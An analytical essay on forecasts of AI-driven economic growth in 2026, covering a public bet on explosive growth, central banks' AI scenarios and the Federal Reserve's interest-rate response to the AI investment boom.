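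In August 2026, Ben Moll arranged a bet on the American economy in public posts on X. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. Moll has staked $40,000 against $10,000 from William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen joined on MacAskill's side and have each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho.

MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American real GDP per person is at least 15 per cent above the highest level reached a year or more earlier. Because the comparison is with a previous peak, a recovery from a deep recession doesn't count. Only humans count towards the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. The stakes rise with inflation, and nobody has to set the money aside in advance. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give the $40,000 to a charity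 that works on AI safety or similar risks.

At odds of 4 to 1, the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 per cent. MacAskill should accept if he thinks the chance is higher, and Moll if he thinks it is lower, so their bet shows only that they disagree about whether it is above or below 20 per cent. Seven years is also a short time for explosive growth to begin, and someone who expected it in 2040 could sensibly take Moll's side.

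Fifteen per cent is a high threshold, which the United States last passed during the Second World War. If American income per person grew by 10 per cent a year from 2027 to 2033, it would nearly double. Moll would still win his bet, but he and Imas would have been wrong to call double-digit growth extremely unlikely.

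## Central banks' scenarios for AI

Central bankers' decisions depend on how fast the economy can grow, but when they discuss AI, they usually describe several scenarios and almost never say how likely each one is. Two of their exercises include a singularity or something close to it. In most of the others, growth stays within the range that rich countries have already experienced.

### The Dallas Fed's chart

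In June 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, one of the Federal Reserve's twelve regional banks, published *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, by Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr. The main chart shows American output per person from 1870 to 2024, followed by four scenarios to 2050. One line extends the trend, and another adds a modest boost from AI. A red line rises steeply to show a benign singularity, in which machines learn to produce everything and scarcity ends. A purple line drops to zero to show a singularity in which hostile machines cause human extinction.

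Wynne and Derr call both singularity scenarios hypothetical and see "little empirical evidence" for giving either much weight. They think it more reasonable to assume that AI will add 0.3 percentage points to yearly productivity growth for a decade, which would raise growth from its long-run rate of 1.9 per cent to 2.2 per cent. If output per person is now about $70,000, the trend alone would take it to about $114,000 by 2050, and AI would add roughly $3,400 more.

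The 0.3 points are the bottom of a range that economists at Goldman Sachs produced, which has a median of 1.5 points and a top of 3. By the same arithmetic, the median would add about $18,000 per person by 2050 and the top about $38,000. The small effect in Wynne and Derr's preferred scenario therefore depends a good deal on their choice of the lowest estimate, and they don't explain that choice.

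Sean Richey, a political scientist at Georgia State University, thinks the chart gave the singularity undeserved credibility. In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, he complains that neither line comes from a model or from data, and calls them "stories with axes". He has a point, because a guess looks more like a projection when it continues a curve of real data. The lines also have technical problems that he doesn't mention. If everybody is dead, output per person is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If scarcity ended, most things would be free, so GDP might well fall.

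But Richey overstates how far the Federal Reserve endorsed the idea. The article carries the usual notice that its views are not those of the Dallas Fed, and its text gives little weight to either line. Eight months later, the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr cited the article in a footnote to a remark that predictions about AI range "from the utopian to the apocalyptic". The chart was more likely to mislead people who saw it without the text.

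### Jobs, productivity and a possible bust

In a speech in Reykjavik, *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Barr (2025) set out the most detailed scenarios for workers, one gradual and one transformative. In the gradual scenario, AI automates some of the tasks in most occupations. There might be fewer programmers, lawyers and commercial drivers, but jobs remain plentiful and real wages rise. In the transformative scenario, AI takes over a broad range of existing jobs, and employment may fall.

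Even then, Barr expected people to keep some work for a while. Plumbers and mechanics need a dexterity that robots may not match cheaply. Patients and parents may insist on human doctors and teachers, and the law will probably still require human judges. These jobs could be the weak links in economists' growth models, though Barr did not estimate how much they would limit output.

By February 2026, Barr had added a third scenario to his earlier two. *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026) kept the gradual scenario, in which productivity grows about as fast as it did in the late 1990s or a little faster. It renamed the transformative scenario a "jobless boom", in which layoffs soar and a large share of the population becomes "essentially unemployable" while the economy grows at an unprecedented rate. In the new scenario, AI stalls because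 companies run short of training data, electricity or money.

The year before, Barr had treated a plateau in AI progress as one version of the gradual scenario, in which workers had time to adjust. He now saw a separate danger in a plateau, because companies had begun to borrow heavily. He cites an estimate that AI investment will require $1 trillion of new debt over five years. If demand for AI then disappoints, lenders and investors will lose money, as they did after the American railway boom of the late nineteenth century. Barr also sees a warning sign in company accounts. Firms have usually written off computer chips over three years, but some now spread the cost of AI chips over five years or more.

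Barr judges that the evidence so far fits the gradual scenario best, though he doesn't rule out the others. He cites an estimate that AI could add 0.3 to 0.9 points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. The top of that range would match the contribution of internet and communications technology in the late 1990s. He adds in a footnote that the effects of earlier inventions fade, so the economy may need AI just to keep productivity growing at its usual rate. Growth could therefore stay on its old trend even if AI added 0.5 points a year.

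Other officials at the Federal Reserve find a jobless boom hard to believe. "I'm not a believer that we're going to have long-term structural unemployment," John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, told a conference in May 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Fed’s Williams Quips Economist Jobs Are Safe as AI Shift Unfolds*. He pointed out that historically, productivity and living standards have risen without leaving large numbers of people permanently out of work. That is good evidence about machines that took over some tasks and left people plenty of others, but weaker evidence about a jobless boom, in which AI also takes over much of the new work.

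Anna Paulson, the president of the Philadelphia Fed, built her scenarios around productivity instead of jobs. In March 2026 she noted that American output per hour had grown by an average of 2.6 per cent a year for the past couple of years, up from 1.5 per cent in the 2010s. She described three ways it might continue:

- **Low:** firms finish their adjustments to the pandemic, and growth sinks back to between 1 and 1.5 per cent.
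- **Medium:** AI causes a surge for three to five years, after which growth settles at about 2.25 per cent, close to the average since the Second World War.
- **High:** AI keeps growth noticeably above 2.25 per cent for the long term.

Over 20 years, annual growth of 1.25 per cent would raise output per hour by 28 per cent, and annual growth of 2.25 per cent would raise it by 56 per cent. Paulson's answer to which path is most likely is "I don't know", and she thinks it will take years to find out. In her descriptions, the medium and high paths may look the same until the surge ends, which could be as late as 2031, and even on the low path the present growth could last a while. Productivity figures for the next few years therefore can't show whether a boom is temporary or lasting.

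All three paths fall far short of explosive growth. Paulson pairs them with long-run interest rates of about 2.5, 3.1 and 3.5 per cent, well below the real rate of about 31 per cent that explosive growth could imply.

### Estimates for Europe and Asia

According to Philip Lane, a member of the executive board of the European Central Bank (ECB), ECB staff estimate that AI would add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the euro area over the coming decade if firms adopted it quickly. TFP would then be 3 to 4 per cent higher after ten years than without AI. If firms adopted AI as slowly as earlier general-purpose technologies, it would add about 0.2 points a year, and TFP would be about 2 per cent higher after ten years.

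European data give some support to both assumptions. The share of euro-area employees who use AI rose from 26 per cent in 2024 to 40 per cent in 2025, much faster than personal computers or the internet spread. Two-thirds of the firms in another ECB survey said their employees used it. But only 7 per cent of firms used it significantly, which fits the slower assumption better.

Lane thinks AI would bring the greatest gains by speeding up innovation, since that would raise the long-run growth rate. The ECB estimates leave this out. They depend on how much of the economy AI can affect, how quickly firms adopt it and how much it saves on each task, so they treat AI as a better tool for existing work. Lane expects the argument about innovation to remain unsettled for a long time, because the effects will take decades to appear, and he focuses on the shorter run. That is sensible for a bank that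 has to set interest rates this year, but it means a low ECB estimate is not evidence against a large effect through faster innovation.

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, also treats AI mainly as another general-purpose technology. In Beijing on 20 October 2026, its chief economist, Edward Robinson, compared AI with electricity. He said it could raise annual TFP growth by up to 0.6 percentage points if adoption were broad enough (Low, 2026, *Monetary policy could turn accommodative as AI productivity gains take hold*). But he thought it was too soon to identify a clear economy-wide rise in productivity. He said the industries that make AI equipment had so far grown mostly by investing more and running their machines harder, which raises output but not TFP.

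The central banks' numbers are not independent of one another, and neither are the forecasts that reuse Acemoglu's method. Robinson took his 0.6 points from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Barr's range of 0.3 to 0.9 comes from a paper by three OECD economists, and Lane includes an OECD estimate in his survey of the research.

### AI that generates ideas

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is more willing to consider an explosion. In *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability*, presented at a conference in Mumbai in September, its general manager, Hernández de Cos (2026), describes three scenarios from the bank's latest annual report. In one, AI permanently raises the growth rate by a fixed amount. The BIS calls this boost "bounded" because growth doesn't keep accelerating, but the boost can still be large. Hernández de Cos compares it to the Industrial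 Revolution.

In the BIS's "transformative AI" scenario, AI improves itself without human help and growth becomes explosive and self-reinforcing. In its "demand bottleneck" scenario, weak consumer spending eventually ends the boom, much as in Rungcharoenkitkul's analysis. Hernández de Cos thinks the outcome will depend on how much AI progress relies on consumer spending, how much competition reduces AI companies' profits, and how quickly AI products and equipment lose their value.

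He does not say which scenario is most likely, but he reports that, in the median published estimate, AI adds about half a percentage point a year to total factor productivity growth. The BIS scenarios are more useful than the lines on the Dallas Fed's chart because they describe causes that economists can look for. For example, if consumer spending weakened while AI investment kept rising, the demand bottleneck would become more plausible.

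In a speech in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, made the strongest case by a central banker that AI differs from earlier technologies. He called AI "super intelligence", or SI, the term President Trump prefers. Warsh uses it for the technology that companies are adopting now, not to forecast that machines will soon surpass people at everything.

Electricity and the internal combustion engine led to decades of further inventions, but people still had to think of them. Warsh said that super intelligence "could supercharge idea generation", according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Warsh Says Super Intelligence Could Transform the US Economy*. He cited Bloom and his colleagues' finding that ideas are getting harder to find. If AI can reverse this, he argued, growth could stay well above its long-run average.

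By their estimate, research effort has to grow about three times as fast as technology. Raising technological progress from 1 to 2 per cent a year would therefore require research effort to grow by about 6 per cent a year instead of 3, for as long as the faster progress lasted. AI companies have been adding computing power far faster than that, so Warsh's hope is reasonable for some years, though much harder to justify as a permanent change. An economic singularity would require a growth rate that keeps rising, whereas Warsh was describing a single increase in the rate.

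Federal Reserve staff have prepared three scenarios, which Warsh described as illustrations. In the best one, workers and owners of capital share the gains, growth stays above its long-run average and nearly everyone who wants a job has one. In another, growth is just as strong, but unemployment rises and "some jobs are displaced, rather than complemented, by technology", in Warsh's words (Inquisitr, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses*, 2026). In the worst, investors lose faith in AI after spending heavily on it. Share prices fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises more noticeably, according to Mint's *Could AI boom trigger a jobs crisis?*. The economy eventually recovers, but without the expected productivity gains.

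The last two scenarios closely resemble Barr's jobless boom and stall. Warsh is more hopeful than many of his colleagues (Rugaber, 2026, *Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*), but he did not claim that the boom had begun. He said that American productivity growth had been fairly strong recently but had not shown a lasting increase, according to EconoTimes' *Fed chair says super intelligence could reshape growth and jobs*.

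| Exercise | Effect on growth | AI that speeds up invention |
|---|---|---|
| Wynne and Derr | 0.3 extra points of productivity growth a year for ten years | Possible, but discussed separately |
| Barr | 0.3 to 0.9 extra points of TFP growth a year | A possible further gain, which may take longer |
| Paulson | Productivity growth of 1 to 1.5, about 2.25, or more than 2.25 per cent | No separate role |
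| Lane | 0.2 to 0.4 extra points of TFP growth a year | The largest possible gain, but outside the ECB estimates |
| Hernández de Cos | About 0.5 extra points of TFP growth a year (median of published estimates) | Yes, in the explosive scenario |
| Robinson | Up to 0.6 extra points of TFP growth a year | No, AI resembles electricity |
| Warsh | Above the long-run average in two scenarios out of three | Yes, his main reason for optimism |

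Working through scenarios in advance helps a central bank's staff know which figures to check first. In two of Warsh's scenarios, for example, unemployment rises for different reasons. In one, machines replace workers while output keeps growing strongly, and cheaper borrowing will do little to bring the old jobs back. In the other, an investment boom collapses and output weakens, so cheaper borrowing may help.

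Scenarios describe possible outcomes without estimating how likely they are. Growth is fast in two of Warsh's three scenarios, but that doesn't make fast growth twice as likely as disappointment, because the staff could have divided the possibilities differently. His list doesn't include an explosion, but that doesn't mean the Federal Reserve has judged one impossible. Warsh said that the most accurate scenario might be one he had not described. "We can't know the future and ought not to pretend otherwise," he said, as quoted in Mint's *Warsh says Fed is gaming out how AI could reshape economy*. For probabilities, readers need forecasts such as those that Karger and colleagues collected.

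### The task force on productivity and jobs

Warsh spoke at a conference for one of five task forces he had announced in June 2026 to review how the Federal Reserve works. The task force on productivity and jobs is to assess the economic effects of new general-purpose technologies, including AI, for the committee that sets interest rates. FedScoop reports that Warsh told Congress in July that the Fed had plenty of talent but that he also wanted to hear from outsiders.

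The outsiders he chose all have ties to AI companies. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) names them as Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI; Asha Sharma, an executive vice president at Microsoft; and the economist Charles Jones, who is on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic.

At a Senate hearing on 15 July, Raphael Warnock asked Warsh whether the task force would include anyone with a different view of AI, such as a representative of workers. Warsh replied that one member was an academic. He meant Jones, so his answer did not address the concern about financial ties. At a press conference on 29 July, Warsh said he had looked for the best experts in the world, including people who might disagree with one another, and wanted each task force to have its own "family fight".

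In a letter of 12 August, published by Senator Warnock's office (2026), Warnock, Elizabeth Warren and four other senators argued that a group whose members all have financial ties to the AI industry can't produce the range of views Warsh says he wants. They asked him to add workers' representatives with no such ties before the task force makes any recommendations.

Warsh's defence is stronger on how much AI will raise growth than on who will gain from it. A job at an AI company does not dictate an economist's opinions, and Jones's published work is much more cautious about growth than the forecasts of Anthropic's chief executive. Jones and Andreessen could easily disagree about the size and timing of a boom. But in a speech at Jackson Hole in August, published by the Federal Reserve, Warsh also asked how much of the surplus would go to AI laboratories, chip makers, energy producers and cloud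 providers, and what that would mean for workers. He said the task force would help to answer such questions. Its leaders work for an AI laboratory, a cloud provider and an investor in AI, so their employers have similar interests in how the surplus is divided.

In November the task force still had three members, according to Mint. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026) lists 13 speakers from outside the Federal Reserve, most of them company executives or academics and none of them trade union officials. One was Nicholas Bloom, whose research Warsh had cited that morning.

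## Why central bankers do not set interest rates on a promised boom

An expected boom raises spending before it raises production. If people become convinced that AI will make the economy much richer in five years, companies start building data centres now, share prices go up, and shareholders feel richer and spend more. The economy can't yet produce more than before, so prices rise. Extra production brings inflation down only later, and only if the forecast was right. According to CNA's *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*, Philip Jefferson, the vice chair of the Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that AI investment was pushing up demand and inflation, and gave no date for the productivity gains that might offset this.

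Faster growth raises the neutral interest rate, which weakens the argument some people make that the Fed can cut rates because a boom is coming. In September 2026 the median Fed policymaker thought the bank's main rate would settle at 3.2 per cent in the long run, up from 3.1 in June, according to Yeni Safak's *Fed signals another rate hike this year* (2026). If AI added one percentage point to long-run growth, the simplest formula linking growth and interest rates would put the neutral rate at about 4.2 per cent. If the Fed then kept its rate at 3.2 per cent, it would be stimulating an economy that was already booming.

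The neutral rate may rise even before the gains arrive. The Fed governor Lisa Cook made this argument in February 2026, in *Opening remarks for the "AI and productivity across the economy" panel*. She noted that companies were investing heavily in data centres and chips even though interest rates were higher than in most of the past 20 years. She thought the neutral rate might fall later, once the gains had largely arrived or if AI gave a larger share of income to the well-off. An AI boom could therefore justify higher rates at first and lower rates later.

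### The St. Louis Fed's exercise

Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Serdar Ozkan, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, simulated this sequence in the bank's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026). In their model of the American economy, households and firms suddenly learn that productivity will be much higher in a year. Households start spending more, like someone who has heard about a future pay rise, and firms invest a little more to prepare. The table shows the results in three cases.

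| Case | Before the gains are due | After the gains are due |
|---|---|---|
| The gains arrive, and the Fed responds to inflation | Growth and inflation rise, and the Fed raises its rate | Inflation falls towards 2 per cent, and the Fed cuts its rate |
| The gains arrive, but the Fed keeps its rate constant | Growth and inflation rise much more | Inflation stays above 2 per cent |
| The gains never arrive | The same as in the first case | Growth drops sharply, inflation stays high, and the Fed keeps its rate above normal |

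A constant interest rate causes trouble in the second case for two reasons. Rising inflation lowers the real rate, which encourages more borrowing. If inflation rises from 2 to 3 per cent, for example, a rate of 4 per cent falls from 2 to 1 per cent in real terms. The productivity gains then raise the neutral rate, so the same interest rate stimulates the economy even more.

The first and third cases are identical for the first three quarters, because nobody yet knows whether the good news is true. The Fed doesn't need to know this to set its rate. It raises the rate during those quarters in both cases because spending has risen but production has not.

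The real wait could be much longer than the model's single year. Total factor productivity growth averaged 1.11 per cent a year between ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and the end of 2025, below its historical average of 1.23 per cent. In 2025 it was 0.32 per cent. The model also assumes that interest rates do not affect productivity. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan acknowledge that higher rates might slow the adoption of AI and so delay the gains. This is the best argument in their article for keeping rates low.

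The third case may also be too pessimistic about inflation. When the dot-com boom ended, inflation fell, and the Fed cut its rate from 6.5 to 1.75 per cent during 2001. But the productivity gains of the 1990s had been real, so that bust doesn't show what would happen after a boom based on gains that never came.

### What Greenspan did in the 1990s

People who want the Fed to assume that AI will raise productivity often cite Alan Greenspan, its chair from 1987 to 2006. Mary Daly, the president of the San Francisco Fed, began her career there in the mid-1990s and describes that period in the bank's *The AI Moment?* (2026). Businesses were then spending heavily on computers, but official productivity growth had barely changed. Unemployment was low, and the standard models implied that the Fed should raise rates before inflation got worse.

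Greenspan distrusted the official figures. At the September 1996 meeting of the Fed's rate-setting committee, he argued that productivity growth was already picking up and helping to contain inflation even though wages were rising strongly. He relied on breakdowns of the national figures, where the improvement was starting to show, and on what executives told him, such as that shops were keeping less stock in warehouses and trucking companies were using satellite navigation to avoid driving empty. Later revisions to the data showed that he was right and that productivity growth had begun to rise before 1995.

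This argument did not lead the Fed to cut rates. The Fed held its rate at 5.25 per cent through the rest of 1996 and raised it to 5.5 per cent in March 1997. It cut the rate by three-quarters of a point in late 1998, but in response to a financial crisis. Between June 1999 and May 2000 it raised the rate six times, to 6.5 per cent, while productivity was still booming. So Greenspan's example supports waiting before raising rates, but not cutting them in advance.

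Economic conditions in 1996 and 2026 were also different. In September 1996 the Fed's rate was more than two points above consumer price inflation, which was about 3 per cent and fell below 2 per cent by the end of 1997. Before the Fed raised its rate in September 2026, the rate was about 0.2 points above inflation. Greenspan had to explain why inflation was lower than the models predicted, and better productivity was a good explanation. In 2026 the official productivity figures were strong but inflation was too high, so productivity alone could not explain it. Daly adds that deregulation, globalisation and stable food and energy prices helped keep inflation low in the 1990s. In 2026 tariffs and a war with Iran were pushing prices up.

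### Warsh's case

Kevin Warsh used the Greenspan comparison before he became chair of the Fed in May 2026. In 2025 he suggested that a surge in productivity from AI could let the Fed keep rates lower than it otherwise would, Mint reports. In a Wall Street Journal article that November, he called AI a significant force against inflation and urged the Fed to stop believing that fast growth and rising pay cause inflation.

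His argument has two parts. The first is that AI lowers costs. If wages and output per hour both rise by 3 per cent, the labour cost of each product stays the same, so the pay rise gives firms no reason to raise prices. The second is that the Fed's models may underestimate how fast AI allows the economy to grow without overheating. At Jackson Hole in August 2026, Warsh pointed out that the Fed observes only what the economy does and has to infer how much it could produce (*In Our Time*, 2026). He also said that wage growth had long been a poor guide to future inflation.

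The labour data partly support him. Average hourly earnings rose by 3.1 per cent in the year to August 2026. If output per hour kept growing at its 2025 rate of 2.2 per cent, labour costs per unit of output were rising by only about 1 per cent a year, so wages are unlikely to explain most of the inflation. But the Fed still has to respond when prices rise for other reasons, especially if total spending is growing faster than production.

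By autumn Warsh was talking about AI differently. In his Jackson Hole speech he said that the recommendations of his task force on AI and productivity would have "no bearing" on current decisions, and that he would be hard pressed to call financial conditions restrictive. In Bangkok in October, he linked the surge in AI investment to inflation, according to *Warsh touts US economic resilience, keeps coy on next rate move* (Almazora, 2026). But in his San Francisco speech of 16 November he again said that AI could raise growth for a long time, and Rugaber noticed that he did not mention inflation.

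These positions are consistent if the inflation comes first and the extra production later. Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, makes the same distinction, calling Warsh's view a long-run bet at a time when AI is clearly adding to inflation. Warsh has not explained how the Fed would recognise when AI's effect on supply exceeded its effect on demand.

### His colleagues' doubts

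Alberto Musalem, the president of the St. Louis Fed, told a conference in Reykjavik in May 2026 that "the demand pressures associated with the AI boom are very real". He saw them in data-centre construction, demand for electricity and memory chips, and spending by people whose AI shares had gone up. He said it was risky to count on productivity growth that had not yet happened.

Cook also warned that if AI replaced workers during a boom, rate cuts might not help them much and could increase inflation. She thought education and training policies might work better. Michael Barr, whose scenarios for AI include both a jobless boom and a stall, said on 18 November that he saw a need for further rate rises.

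Other central banks faced the same choice. At the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal, Warsh discussed AI with Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, and the governors of the British and Canadian central banks, Andrew Bailey and Tiff Macklem. The Next Web's *AI’s hopes and fears take over the world’s big central-bank gathering* (2026) reports that most policymakers there thought it risky to cut rates in anticipation of a productivity leap that had not arrived. Warsh said that inflation was still too high. Lagarde said that Europe lagged in AI investment and had few of the leading companies, but that Europe and the United States depended on each other for progress.

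### Chips, copper and electricity

Fed officials first disagreed about how much the AI boom was affecting prices. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, July 28–29, 2026* (2026) report large price increases for chips and steel used in data centres, and upward pressure on the prices of smartphones, computers, software and electricity. Chip makers can't build new factories in a few months, so when data centres buy more memory, phone makers have to pay more for theirs. Electricians, machinists and engineers in industries connected to the boom were also getting notable pay rises. Rugaber adds copper to the list and reports that smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record.

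General inflation rises when total spending grows faster than total production, so expensive phones don't necessarily raise it. If households spend more on phones and have less left for restaurants, restaurants may have to hold their prices down. In July, several officials thought the AI boom had affected only a few kinds of consumer goods. Several others thought it was already raising demand across the economy, or soon would, and a few thought it was too early to tell.

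By late October the second view had gained ground. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’*, quotes minutes in which several officials said the pressure was spreading "beyond industries directly affected by data center construction". But AI was only one cause of inflation. In the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, September 15–16, 2026* (2026), the staff attribute most of the increase over the past year to tariffs, energy and other input costs, and AI-related prices for technology goods, without saying how much each contributed. Diesel, which affects the cost of almost everything that travels by truck, cost 71 per cent more than a year earlier, according to CBS News' *Federal Reserve raises interest rates for the first time since 2023* (2026).

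### The September rise and what followed

In July the committee voted by nine to three to keep the Fed's rate at 3.5 to 3.75 per cent, with Warsh in the majority. The three dissenters wanted an increase. On 16 September all 12 members voted to raise the rate by a quarter of a point, to between 3.75 and 4 per cent, the first rise since July 2023. Xinhua's *U.S. Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years* (2026) quotes their statement that "productivity growth is strong". The members raised the rate despite this because inflation was well above the Fed's 2 per cent target.

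Warsh attributed the decision to a stronger economy, high inflation and trouble abroad, according to EY's *FOMC Meeting, September 15-16* (2026). Anews' *Most Fed officials see need for another rate hike* (2026) reports that many officials also saw higher rates as insurance against lasting inflation. They generally expected AI to raise potential output in the coming years but were very unsure when and by how much.

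Whether 3.75 to 4 per cent is a high rate depends on future inflation. The policymakers' long-run rate of 3.2 per cent includes 2 per cent inflation, so it implies a neutral real rate of about 1.2 per cent. Inflation was 3.6 per cent in the year to September, by the measure the Fed prefers. If it stays there, the Fed's real rate is only about 0.3 per cent, which still stimulates the economy. If inflation falls to 2.3 per cent in 2027, as policymakers forecast, the real rate is about 1.6 per cent, which is slightly restrictive.

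In October the committee kept the rate unchanged by ten votes to two. Cook and Beth Hammack, the president of the Cleveland Fed, wanted an immediate rise. Members of the majority wanted more time to see, among other things, whether AI investment would last, according to The Standard's *'Almost all' Fed policymakers saw further interest rate hikes as likely*. Share prices fell sharply in November because investors doubted the returns from AI, then recovered some of the loss. At the end of the month, Irwin (2026) still thought another increase was likely at the meeting on 8 and 9 December (*What a wobbling stock market means for Fed rate hikes*).

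Some economists doubt that raising interest rates can do much about AI-related inflation. Paul Donovan of the bank UBS told clients that the Fed had little influence over AI-related demand, and that to offset it the Fed would have to push other parts of the economy close to recession. The arithmetic supports him, since a quarter-point rise on $1 trillion of debt costs $2.5 billion a year, which is tiny beside the hundreds of billions that the largest technology companies are investing. Small businesses and people with car loans would feel the rise more.

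Austan Goolsbee, the president of the Chicago Fed, replies that the Fed has one tool and doesn't have to aim it at each industry. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *Warsh describes AI as a "hinge point" for the future of the United States*, he also says that data centres are business investment, so higher borrowing costs may affect them. These costs could strongly affect companies that depend on loans, but would matter less to those that pay from their profits. But if the Fed slows mostly housing and small firms, controlling an AI boom hurts people who gain little from it.

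### Two possible mistakes

The Fed could ignore a real boom. Suppose AI has raised the economy's potential growth from 2 to 3 per cent and the Fed holds actual growth at 2. After a year, output is about 1 per cent, or $300 billion, lower than it could have been, and some people are needlessly out of work. Inflation should then be lower than the Fed expected, which would give it a reason to cut rates. The economy could recover most of the lost output, unless high rates had also stopped firms from adopting AI.

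The Fed could also act on a boom that doesn't come. It made a similar mistake in the 1970s, when productivity growth slowed and the Fed took years to realise how much less the economy could produce. The economist Athanasios Orphanides has argued that this error led it to keep interest rates too low. Oil prices also rose steeply, and inflation passed 10 per cent. By then firms and workers expected high inflation and set prices and wages accordingly. Bringing inflation down took very high interest rates and a recession in which unemployment rose above 10 per cent.

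The second mistake is more dangerous in 2026 because inflation has been above target for nearly six years and people may start to expect it to stay there. If inflation were 1.5 per cent, the Fed could reasonably take the risk that Greenspan took.

If AI investment suddenly collapsed, the Fed might need to cut rates quickly. In Lichtenberg's article, Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo estimates that this investment accounted for about 65 per cent of American growth over three quarters, though he says the share is probably somewhat smaller after subtracting imports. Irwin notes that the Fed became more willing to cut rates quickly after market turmoil in 2001, 2007, 2016 and 2019. But inflation was below target in the 2010s, and in 2026 the Fed had much less room to respond before it was sure that a slump had begun.

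Central bankers can take this position without believing that a singularity is impossible. Changes in interest rates mostly affect spending over the next year or two, and the Fed's September projections for growth and inflation gave yearly figures only up to 2029. Jefferson expects AI to increase what the economy can produce "substantially but gradually", according to Stocktwits' *Fed Vice Chair Says AI’s Trillion-Dollar Infrastructure Push Is Adding To Inflation*. Even a central banker who was sure that explosive growth would begin in 2035 would have no reason to cut rates in 2026. If firms and households were equally sure, they would probably borrow and spend enough to force the central banker to raise rates.
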